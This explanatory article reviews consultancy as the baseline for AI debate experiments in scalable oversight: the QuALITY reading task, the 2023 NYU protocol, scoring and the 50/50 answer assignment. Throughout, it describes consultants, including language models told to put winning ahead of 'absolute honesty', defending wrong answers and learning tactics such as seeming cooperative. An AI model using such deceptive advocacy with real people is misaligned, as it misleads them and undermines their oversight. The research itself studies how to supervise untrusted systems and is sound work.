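# Consultancy as the comparison baseline for AI debate experiments

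## What is consultancy, and why did debate experiments need it?

Consultancy is an experimental set-up in research on how people can supervise AI systems. A judge must choose between two answers to a question but lacks the information that would settle it. A single advisor, the consultant, has that information and argues for one of the answers, assigned at random. Half of all consultants therefore defend the wrong answer, and the judge has to work out from the conversation whether this one does. Researchers mainly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two equally able advisors argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. When they report that debate helps people find the truth, they usually mean that judges did better with two opposed advisors than with one.

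### Scalable oversight and the debate proposal

Debate and consultancy both belong to the study of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after an AI system has reached or passed human ability. Developers now shape language models largely by having people rate the outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and these ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to recognise a correct answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Someone who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct or give the model useful feedback on it.

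*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting the missing help from the AI itself. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but each agent has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's answer. The scheme rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

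Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent supplies an argument x about a question q and H checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x). These questions make up the class NP, where a good answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the answer stands only if some argument x survives every possible reply. With perfect play and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger than NP.

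Counting primes shows what an opponent adds. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge can test any single number but has no time to test them all, so the judge can't check Alice's total. In a debate, Alice must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice must then split that half, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since human judges are fuzzier than algorithms and trained models will not play perfectly. It still illustrates the promised benefit of debate, which is that an opponent can take the judge beyond the arguments the judge could check unaided, where a single agent would have to stop.

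### A judge who knows less on purpose

To test the idea, an experimenter needs advisors who are more capable than the judge and an independent way of knowing who was right. In 2018 no AI system was better than people at open-ended argument, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the advisors a source that the judge cannot see. The advisors' extra knowledge then stands in for better reasoning. This is usually called information asymmetry.

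One debate experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one not. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a third program that saw nothing else of the image. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for chosen ones. A strength of the design is that the judge saw the same number of pixels in each comparison. But the experiment never had a single program choose all the pixels, so it can't separate the benefit of well-informed choices from the benefit of a contest.

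Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a more general approach and called it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then look for methods that let the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of medical text, much of it wrong. Bowman and colleagues turn this example into an experiment that tests whether people with no medical training can get reliable advice from the model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

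Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a reduced version in which an answer key replaced the experts and participants could question the model but not retrain it. In one of their two tasks, people had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with a chat assistant that had access to the story. The best result the researchers got from the model by itself was 66.9%. The sample was small, with four participants and 100 questions per condition, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant who had scored 89% without help. The assistant was not assigned an answer to defend, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later likened the arrangement to a consultancy in which the consultant picks its own answer.

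### The QuALITY reading task

The stories came from *QuALITY*, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions that most debate experiments have used since. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), at New York University, collected English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), many of them out-of-copyright science-fiction stories. Writers read each text in full and composed ten questions on it, each with four possible answers. Five people then tried every question in 45 seconds, with the text on screen for 40 of them, while others read the whole text and answered with no time limit. The questions that most of the timed readers got wrong form the HARD subset, 3,360 of the 6,737 questions that survived screening. New readers with no time limit, voting in groups of three, got 89.1% of a sample of the HARD questions right. Picking the option that shares the most words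 with the text gives 26.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish, who helped make the dataset, and colleagues ran two debate studies on these questions, one with a single turn of argument and one with two. Neither produced a significant gain in judge accuracy, the share of questions for which the judge's final answer is correct. Judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspected that judges learned enough from skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments. They also noted that debaters faced at most one rebuttal and that judges could not ask them questions.

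Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, changed all of this. Their judges could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote, including short quotations from the story that the software marked as verbatim. The judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The researchers cut the four options to two: the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor. They also dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story. The debaters were people, many from the university's debating team, who stood in for more capable future AI systems.

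This arrangement is useful because the experimenter knows the correct answer and can create a gap in expertise by withholding the story. General knowledge is nearly useless to the judges because the story is fiction. In 91% of the debates, they put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument. But the gap is only in access to the text. Kenton and colleagues call this limit on the judge artificial and expect superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning and skill as well. Michael and colleagues list the same limitation for their own results.

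### What a better score would prove

The obvious comparison is with a judge who answers without seeing the story or having an advisor. Kenton and colleagues call this condition "QA without article", and Akbir Khan and colleagues call it "naive" in a 2024 study. On QuALITY questions with two options, this judge is close to chance, as those opening probabilities show.

A score well above 50% is therefore easy to get but hard to interpret. The judge of a debate reads genuine excerpts from the story, explanations by two people who have read all of it, and their objections to each other, while a judge working alone reads none of this. The excerpts and explanations would surely have produced some of the gain even without the objections, and a comparison with the judge alone doesn't show how much. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the extreme case,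 in which a QuALITY debate runs so long that the debaters have quoted the entire story and the judge can read it and ignore the debate. Michael and colleagues discouraged this by slightly reducing the judge's score for every extra round, and their human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. But even 3.5% can help a judge who has read none of the story a lot if it is chosen by someone who knows which passages matter.

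There was also a substantive reason to doubt that the opposing debater helped the judge much. Bowman explains in the talk that the New York protocol protects the judge from false conclusions in two ways. The judge is meant to stay uncertain until someone has made a fully satisfactory case, and a second debater is there to attack bad claims. He calls these safeguards somewhat redundant. If he is right, a sceptical judge who cross-examines one advisor and insists on evidence might do nearly as well as one who hears two.

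Consultancy tests that by removing the opponent while keeping the informed advisor, the quotations and the judge's right to ask questions. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotation, so that a round of consultancy can contain as much material as a round of debate.

| Condition | Story text the judge sees | Arguments the judge reads | Can anyone rebut them? |
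|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | None | – |
| Consultancy | Excerpts from one advisor | For one answer | Only the judge, by asking questions |
| Debate | Excerpts from two advisors | For both answers | Yes, the other debater |
| Judge with the full text | All of it | None | – |

Debate and consultancy still differ in more than one respect, as the table shows. Removing the opponent removes both the rebuttals and the case for the other answer. This did not matter much for Michael and colleagues' question, which was whether an adversary helps the judge at all, but it matters a good deal for explaining why the adversary helps.

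### A baseline that arrived halfway

Michael and colleagues collected the data for their study from February to August 2023, but developed the consultancy condition only in June and added AI debaters in July. They acknowledge that this timing left the comparison imperfectly controlled. The mix of judges and debaters changed over those months, and the study ended with 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies.

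Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies, a difference just within the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.04). It remained barely significant (p = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for some judges being better than others. However, that model does not account for practice. They report that when they began regular sessions to review mistakes, participants were already experienced in debates but still learning how to handle consultancies. Some of debate's lead could come from this extra experience, but their figures don't show how much.

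Other researchers adopted the baseline anyway. Michael says in his talk that the New York study was the first to use consultancy to measure progress on debate. Khan and colleagues used it in 2024 in experiments with language models as advisors. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to win debates, later added further versions of it. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used it on nine tasks, going beyond reading comprehension to include mathematics, logic and questions about images. They thought it was probably an easy baseline to beat, because its advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time.

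## How is a consultancy session run?

A consultancy in the 2023 New York study was a written exchange between an advisor who had read a story and a judge who had not. They took turns writing on a website, and Michael and colleagues set aside hours each week when everyone worked at the same time so that replies came quickly. All 19 participants served as both advisors and judges. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because the first session would have revealed parts of it. Participants did not learn who their partner was until the session ended.

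### The 2023 protocol

After the consultant is randomly assigned an answer, the judge states a probability for each answer and adds any initial thoughts. The consultant then argues for the assigned answer in up to 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words), of which up to 500 may be quotations from the story. The software highlights quotations that match the text word for word, so the judge can be sure they are in the story. The consultant could still explain them unfairly, leave out passages that matter more, or invent claims in the unhighlighted text.

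From then on the judge and consultant alternate. On each turn the judge can write up to 750 characters, perhaps to ask a question, assess the evidence so far, or demand proof of a particular point. The judge also revises the two probabilities, which the consultant can see. If the probability of its answer drops from 60% to 40%, the consultant knows that its last argument failed, which is as useful to a dishonest consultant as to an honest one.

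The judge decides when to stop, with no limit on the number of rounds, and the latest probabilities become the final judgment. Human consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for human debates. When a session ends, the website shows both participants the correct answer. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback because they could collect only a limited number of sessions and wanted judges to learn from their mistakes, though someone supervising a real AI system might not get such feedback.

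In a debate, the software shows the judge neither speech until both debaters have submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write. A consultancy has only one speaker and so cannot use this safeguard, and a judge could in principle take a slow reply as a sign of dishonesty.

### Why the consultant gets twice the space

The consultant can write 1,500 characters a turn, 500 of which can be quotations from the story. These limits are double those of a single debater, so that judges can see as much of the story per round in consultancy as in debate. Otherwise, the extra evidence alone might explain a better score in debate. Michael and colleagues chose the debaters' limits of 750 and 250 characters after pilot experiments in which people did not always fill longer limits and sometimes could not fit a complete argument into shorter ones. The stories averaged 27,700 characters,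 so 500 characters of quotation is at most 1.8% of a typical story.

Advisors may write the same amount per round in consultancy and debate, but judges did not read equal amounts. Human consultants wrote an average of 1,004 characters a round, including 402 characters of new quotations, while pairs of debaters wrote 1,319, including 362 of new quotations. Consultancies also ran for more rounds, so their judges saw 5.8% of the story, against 3.5% in debates. A shortage of quotations therefore can't explain why judges did worse in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote more because the judge has little reason to trust anything else they write. In a debate, a claim without a supporting quotation can still gain credibility if the opponent fails to refute it.

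Doubling the character limit also gives a consultant who defends the wrong answer 1,500 characters a round, twice as many as a dishonest debater, while nobody argues for the right answer. An experimenter can match debate on text per round or on text per answer defended, but not both, because consultancy has only one advisor.

### How the judge's score works

The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

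where p is the probability that the judge finally puts on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is certain, right and stops at once. A judge who puts 50% on each answer and stops immediately scores log₂(0.5) = −1, the value of a coin flip.

Suppose a judge continues for three extra rounds and finishes with 90% on the correct answer. The score is −0.15 for the remaining doubt and −0.15 for the extra rounds, or −0.30 in total. If the judge instead puts 90% on the wrong answer, the correct one has only 10%, and the score is −3.32 − 0.15 = −3.47.

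The scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that judges maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect −0.88 before the deduction for length. If the same judge reports 90%, the expected score falls to −1.10, because the judge still has a 30% chance of being wrong and the penalty for that is now much larger. The deduction for length doesn't change this, since it is the same whatever probability the judge reports.

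Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round by considering a judge who is already 90% sure. For this judge, another round is worth the penalty if it raises their confidence by only two percentage points. They hoped this would keep judges going until they were very confident or had nothing more to learn. But for a judge starting at 50%, a single round is worth the penalty only if it raises their confidence in one of the answers to about 64%. An undecided judge who expects the evidence to arrive slowly would therefore need to expect enough progress over several rounds to justify continuing.

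Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, compared with −0.89 for judges of human debates. The consultancy judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by reporting 50–50 at the start and ending the session, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident errors. For example, a judge who is right three times out of four and always reports 95% confidence loses 0.07 on each correct judgment and 4.32 on each error. That averages −1.14 before any deduction for length and −1.29 after three extra rounds. If the same judge had always reported 75%, the average before the deduction would have been −0.81. Michael and colleagues found that judges of human consultancies were overconfident.

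Judges were paid by the hour regardless of their score, so the score motivated them only through a leaderboard. Debaters also had a leaderboard, and each scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer. The researchers didn't deduct points from debaters for length, because that would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly. Judges of debates often stopped too early, even though their deduction for length was small. Michael and colleagues think the time and effort of another round may also have discouraged judges from continuing, which the scoring formula didn't account for.

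A scoring rule only works if people understand it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a different proper scoring rule while training its human judges. The judges found it confusing, and many concluded that they would score well by always giving the most confident answer. The researchers dropped the score, asked judges for well-calibrated probabilities and had them spend an hour or two on an online calibration game.

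### What the judge's questions are for

A consultancy session has no opponent to present the passage that disproves a false case, so the judge must get it from the consultant, who may be trying to hide it.

An example from Khan and colleagues shows the difficulty of judging a one-sided argument. The question is about a story whose narrator, Corrigan, meets a man called Gorb who claims to be from another planet. A language model argues that Corrigan is suspicious of Gorb and does not see him as a hero. It quotes Corrigan drawing the line "at getting bilked myself" and dismissing Gorb with "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." A second model, standing in for the judge, gave this answer a probability of 99.98%. The argument was written for a debate, but a single placeholder sentence replaced the opponent's reply, so the second model was in much the same position as a judge who has heard only a consultant's opening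 statement.

Both quotations come from the same encounter. A judge who has read nothing else can't tell whether Corrigan later changes his mind, and a consultant who knows he does would have no reason to mention it. The judge's obvious next step is to ask for a passage from the end of the story.

The New York judges learned to ask for this kind of thing. In regular review meetings, participants collected advice for judges and consultants. One suggestion was to request two quotations, one from the beginning of the story and one from the end, and to use the full 500-character allowance. Another was to give a quotation's line number and ask the consultant to extend it. Judges could also choose at random from the parts of the story that the consultant had not covered. A dishonest consultant who has to explain an inconvenient passage may contradict themselves.

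Asking directly for evidence for the other answer worked less well, because the consultant could lie and say the story contained none. The judge might then wonder why anyone would have offered that answer if nothing in the story supported it. Dishonest consultants were therefore advised that seeming cooperative can help, especially once the judge becomes suspicious. Judges were advised not to believe consultants merely because they engage with the questions.

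Judges did better when they asked the consultant for evidence *against* the other answer, a request that is harder to refuse. They could also present the consultant with the best case they could imagine for the other answer. Both honest and dishonest consultants would then look harder for passages to disprove it, and the more a dishonest consultant has to write, the more chances the judge has to catch a lie.

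The study also used GPT-4 as a consultant, and judges needed different tactics to question it. They often struggled to get new quotations from it, and about 26% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 2% for human consultants. Participants recommended asking for bulleted lists, or for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal that the model was defending the wrong answer.

Judges in some of the human consultancies drew out the right evidence through careful questioning, but in about half of their mistakes they failed to get it from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect questioning to become harder when the evidence is spread over much more material or the consultant is better at concealing it. They still think that letting the judge ask questions makes consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline. Debate would more easily outperform a consultancy in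 which the judge could only read a one-sided case.

### How later studies changed the session

Khan and colleagues used language models as consultants and both people and models as judges. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the consultant and four models of varying strength as judges. Both kept the basic arrangement but changed many details.

| | Michael and colleagues (human consultants) | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
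|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned answer | Random, 50% each | Both answers for every question with model judges; random for each transcript with human judges | Both answers for every question |
| Number of rounds | The judge decides | Three | Three |
| Who asks the questions | The judge | GPT-4-Turbo or the human judge | The model judge |
| Hidden reasoning before each argument | – | Yes | Yes |
| Consultant's aim | Raise the judge's probability for the assigned answer | Win, ahead of "absolute honesty" | Argue that the assigned answer is correct |
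| Final judge | People | People or models | Models |

Running both answers gives every question one honest and one dishonest consultancy, so dishonest consultants can't get easier questions by chance. This is easy with model judges, which don't remember earlier sessions. Human judges do, so in their human trial Khan and colleagues randomly chose which answer the consultant defended. They also avoided giving each judge exactly as many honest consultants as dishonest ones, because a judge who had agreed with the first several might then have expected the next to be dishonest. To correct for uneven draws, they calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

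With a fixed length, the judge no longer decides when to stop. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because this allows two questions to be answered, and because the New York judges had often ended sessions too soon. They limited the consultant to 300 words a round and each debater to 150, keeping the 2023 principle that both formats should have the same amount of text per round. The limit was especially important for their model judges, which tended to favour longer arguments even when they were worse.

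Both later studies let the consultant reason privately before writing and showed the judge only the finished argument. Khan and colleagues used this private reasoning to keep the consultant on its assigned side. Before planning an argument, the model had to restate the answer it was defending and remind itself not to concede. They also told it that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

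These instructions addressed a practical problem. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer, they often admitted that it was wrong. A judge who reads such an admission needs no skill to choose correctly, so admissions inflate judge accuracy without improving the protocol. Rephrasing a small part of the consultant's prompt led to admissions on a further 3% of questions.

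The researchers chose the prompts that won most often, not the ones that led to the most accurate judgments. They gave the consultant the same prompt whichever answer it had to defend. In earlier trials, they had given consultants defending the wrong answer tips on how to deceive. Judgments became more accurate, but usually because the consultant admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

Arnesen and colleagues changed the exchange the most, by removing the judge's questions. Their judge reads a case and decides. This is much simpler to run, but the judge loses its only way to ask for what the consultant has left out.

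### Do questions and extra rounds help?

Khan and colleagues had people judge two versions of each protocol. In the static version, the judge reads a finished transcript and chooses an answer. In the interactive version, the judge types a message after each of the first two rounds and waits 30 to 60 seconds for the models to respond. Static debates contain no questions, but static consultancies include questions from GPT-4-Turbo, so comparing the two versions of consultancy means comparing a person's own questions with a model's.

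Human judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones. This surprised the researchers, because judges can steer an interactive debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The researchers also found no significant difference between static and interactive consultancy.

The figures are still consistent with a small effect. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, but the result was much clearer in the static one (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Debate accuracy did not change, and judges made roughly equal numbers of judgments under each protocol, so the weaker result suggests that the gap narrowed, which would mean that judges did somewhat better when they could question the consultant. This is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea that questions matter more when no opponent raises objections.

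Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of session length by cutting sessions from three rounds to one. With a single round, the consultant makes a case and the judge decides before any question can be answered, so the test also removes the effect of questioning. They found no significant effect on judge accuracy in either consultancy or debate, and concluded that more rounds do not help the judge for these tasks and models.

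They describe this as consistent with what Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY, but it matches only the debate results, not the consultancy ones. Khan and colleagues ran sessions of up to six rounds with model judges on 400 QuALITY questions. Longer debates did not improve accuracy, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. In consultancies, overall accuracy rose with more rounds, while honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that model judges tend to go along with a consultant, and that this tendency weakens as the judges ask more questions.

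Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. In six of Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks, the consultant had no hidden text, so the judge's questions could not bring out a withheld passage. Their longest sessions also had only three rounds, compared with six in Khan and colleagues' study. The evidence that further rounds help when the consultant has something to hide in a long story is therefore stronger than the null result suggests, although it comes from model judges. Neither study measured how much human judges gain from questioning a consultant instead of deciding after a single argument.

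## Why must the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time?

A judge questions a consultant because the consultant might be defending the wrong answer, and the experimenter decides how often that happens. A judge who knew that the consultant always defended the true answer could score 100% by agreeing every time, and could do the same by disagreeing every time if the consultant always defended the false one. More generally, when the consultant is right a fraction q of the time, a judge who knows q can score the larger of q and 1 − q without reading the argument. This score is lowest when q is one half, at 50%, the same as guessing.

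In 2023, Michael and colleagues briefly explained that they chose one half because it makes the two answers equally likely at the start, as in a debate. Julian Michael defended the rule at more length in a reply to Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a post proposing that the consultant choose which answer to defend.

### Michael's defence

A debate starts at even odds because each answer has a defender, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that someone is arguing for an answer. Michael wanted the final accuracies of debate and consultancy to be comparable, so consultancy had to start at even odds too. He had already made this point in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, noting that a judge who guesses scores 50% under either method.

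In his reply to Roger, Michael considers what would happen if debate were instead compared with a model trained with RLHF that is right 90% of the time. A supervisor could defer to this model on every question and score 90% without supervising anything. A debate judge cannot do this, because the format does not indicate which answer the model would have given. If debate then produced 84% accuracy, it would look worse than the RLHF model, but the 90% would only show how good that model already was. Michael thinks the fair comparison for such a model would be one trained by debate that also attaches probabilities to its answers. When he wrote, researchers had not yet got debate training to work, so they had no good way to obtain those probabilities and started from 50/50 instead.

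Some critics of consultancy agree that the consultant should not choose which answer to defend. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes OpenTrust, a method in which the model chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any method that relies on a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight.

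Michael's other argument is that even odds make a difference between methods easier to detect. He wants to measure how much useful information a supervisor gets from each method. At even odds, the judge starts out missing one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a fair coin flip. If the judge already knows that the model's answer is 90% likely to be right, only 0.47 bits are missing, which leaves less room for the methods to differ. Michael adds that researchers would have to correct for unequal starting points before comparing the methods, and that human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated.

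Assigning the wrong answer half the time also gives a larger sample of sessions in which judges could catch a false answer. The New York study had 96 human consultancies, so about 48 consultants defended a false answer. If judges catch 60% of these, the standard error of that rate is about 7 percentage points. If consultants were right 90% of the time, only about ten of the 96 sessions would have a false answer, and the standard error would be about 15 points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, make the general point that random assignment gives an experiment equal power to study cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

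However, randomly assigning the consultant's answer gives the judge even odds of being right only if the judge has no prior opinion on the question, as with the New York study's unfamiliar stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which judges already had opinions. Debate helped by 4–10% overall, but the gain on COVID-19 claims was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges who had started out wrong.

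### What accuracy measures at even odds

Under the 50/50 rule, judge accuracy is the average of two numbers: accuracy when the consultant is honest and accuracy when it is dishonest. Let h be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and d the share of dishonest ones. The judge is right after believing an honest consultant or disbelieving a dishonest one, so

accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d)

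When consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge scores 50% by believing all of them (h = d = 1), none of them (h = d = 0), or a random 70% of them (h = d = 0.7). The score rises above 50% only if the judge believes honest consultants more often than dishonest ones.

In the New York study, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so d = 0.40. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half the consultants were honest, judges believed about 88% of those. The formula gives ½ + ½(0.88 − 0.40) = 0.74.

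The formula counts only whether the judge believes the consultant, so it can miss a difference that the judge has noticed. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a consultant defend it. In a separate session, a consultant defends the false answer and the judge gives that answer 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the true one. The judge picks the more probable answer each time, so it is right once and wrong once, for an accuracy of 50%.

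If a judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, a cutoff of 0.5 leads the judge to accept both answers. The judge is then right half the time, the same as a coin flip, and accuracy doesn't reflect that the judge found the honest consultant more convincing. With a cutoff of 0.7, the judge would have been right both times.

### The same judges with a consultant who is usually right

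Outside an experiment, a model that answers a question is usually trying to get it right. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text it could read. To estimate how the 2023 judges would have scored with a consultant who is similarly right 90% of the time, we can weight their accuracy with honest consultants by 0.9 and their accuracy with dishonest ones by 0.1.

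If human consultants were honest in 90% of sessions, judges would be right in 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85% of them. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 74% of sessions when it was honest and 87% when it was dishonest, so the same weighting gives 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 87% = 75%.

| | Accuracy, honest consultant | Accuracy, dishonest consultant | Consultant right half the time | Consultant right 90% of the time |
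|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of human consultants | 88% | 60% | 74% | 85% |
| Judges of GPT-4 consultants | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% |
| A judge who always believes | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The judges behave identically in the last two columns, but the ranking changes completely. Simple trust comes last at even odds and first at 90%. The judge from the 0.8 and 0.6 example believes both consultants, so their accuracy rises from 50% to 90% without their learning anything. Human debate also loses its ten-point lead over human consultancy, scoring 84% to consultancy's 85%. Michael wanted to keep differences like these out of the comparison.

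Judges of human consultants wrongly rejected 12% of honest ones and caught 60% of dishonest ones. At those rates, if a consultant is right a fraction q of the time, questioning it makes the judge more accurate than simply trusting it only when 0.60 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.12 × q, that is, when q is below about 83%. Above that, the judge rejects more true answers than false ones.

All of this assumes that judges would behave the same way however often the consultant was right, which is unrealistic. A judge who knew that the consultant was right nine times in ten should demand much stronger grounds before rejecting its answer. By Bayes' rule, evidence that would move a judge from even odds to four to one against the consultant would still leave this judge favouring the consultant by nine to four. Such a judge would believe more honest consultants and catch fewer dishonest ones. If the judge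 weighed everything correctly, the score could not fall below 90%, since the judge could always accept the consultant's answer.

Real judges may not weigh everything correctly. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They selected the questions so that a language model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that the model was right most of the time. Participants answered alone, talked to the model and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy across all participants rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

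This study allows the same calculation in reverse. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. They must then have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model had been right half the time, the same judgments would have been about 60% accurate, ten points better than guessing or always trusting the model. The participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve on a model that was right three times in four. The 60% is probably too high, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer is supposed to keep defending it.

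### The charge that consultancy is too easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the 50/50 rule makes consultancy a weak baseline, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same criticism more strongly. They argue that a win for debate shows only that always hearing both sides is better than "hearing only the wrong side 50% of the time". They consider this worth knowing, but think it doesn't help compare methods with one another or find the best one. Roger describes ordinary consultancy as a one-round debate with one side removed at random. He expects it to lose almost every time, except when the judge is easily distracted by irrelevant information.

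With human advisors, judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with about 88% of consultancies with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. Debate's average lead of ten points combines a loss of two points from the honest half and a gain of twelve from the dishonest half, where the judge heard only the wrong side. The small loss could easily be noise.

Still, debate doesn't always beat consultancy. When GPT-4 played the advisors in the same study, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that hearing only the wrong side hardly hurt judges' accuracy. The objection assumes that the consultant can make a false answer sound true.

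When the consultant can do this, judging a consultancy is harder than judging a debate. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, a judge who sees both arguments only has to notice that the case for the true answer is stronger, while a judge who sees one has to decide whether it is as strong as a case for a true answer should be. According to a footnote in Roger's post, even if the true answer is always easier to defend, ordinary consultancy reliably finds it only when the judge knows what "as convincing as a correct answer" looks like.

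The 2023 judges do not seem to have known how much to trust a consultant. They believed about 64% of human consultants, though only half were honest, and a little over 40% of GPT-4 consultants. They were too lenient with the humans, who lied skillfully, and too strict with GPT-4, which was often unconvincing when it was telling the truth. Practice might correct this, but a judge would have to learn a new standard for each consultant and each kind of question.

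In the discussion of *Open consultancy*, Akbir Khan said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert judge might accept whichever one they were shown. A debate judge has to choose between the two answers, and the probabilities they assign must add up to 1. Separate consultancies don't have this constraint, so the same judge can give 0.8 to one answer in one session and 0.6 to its rival in another.

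Khan used this against Roger's proposal, but it also helps explain why debate tends to beat ordinary consultancy. Part of debate's advantage comes from letting the judge compare two arguments, which would help even if the debaters never answered each other. Roger's model assumes that each argument is as strong beside the other as it is alone. He calls this assumption somewhat unrealistic, and Khan objects that the whole purpose of debate is for the two experts to interact.

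### A test of debate or a rival to it

Roger partly accepted Michael's defence. He thought ordinary consultancy was a reasonable "debugging baseline" for researchers asking how to make debate work, because it shows what happens without the opponent. Other researchers ask how people can get reliable answers from experts they do not trust. He thought they should compare debate with the best available alternative that would still be safe if the expert were trying to deceive them.

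Michael's argument is convincing if the aim is to find out what an opponent contributes. The judge should then start with the same information in both conditions, and 50/50 assignment ensures this. But the argument only justifies the even odds, not letting the judge hear from just one side. An experimenter could keep the even odds and show the judge two separate consultants, one for each answer, as some later studies did. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues mostly object to the one-sidedness, so a researcher can accept both their criticism and Michael's reason for the 50/50 rule.

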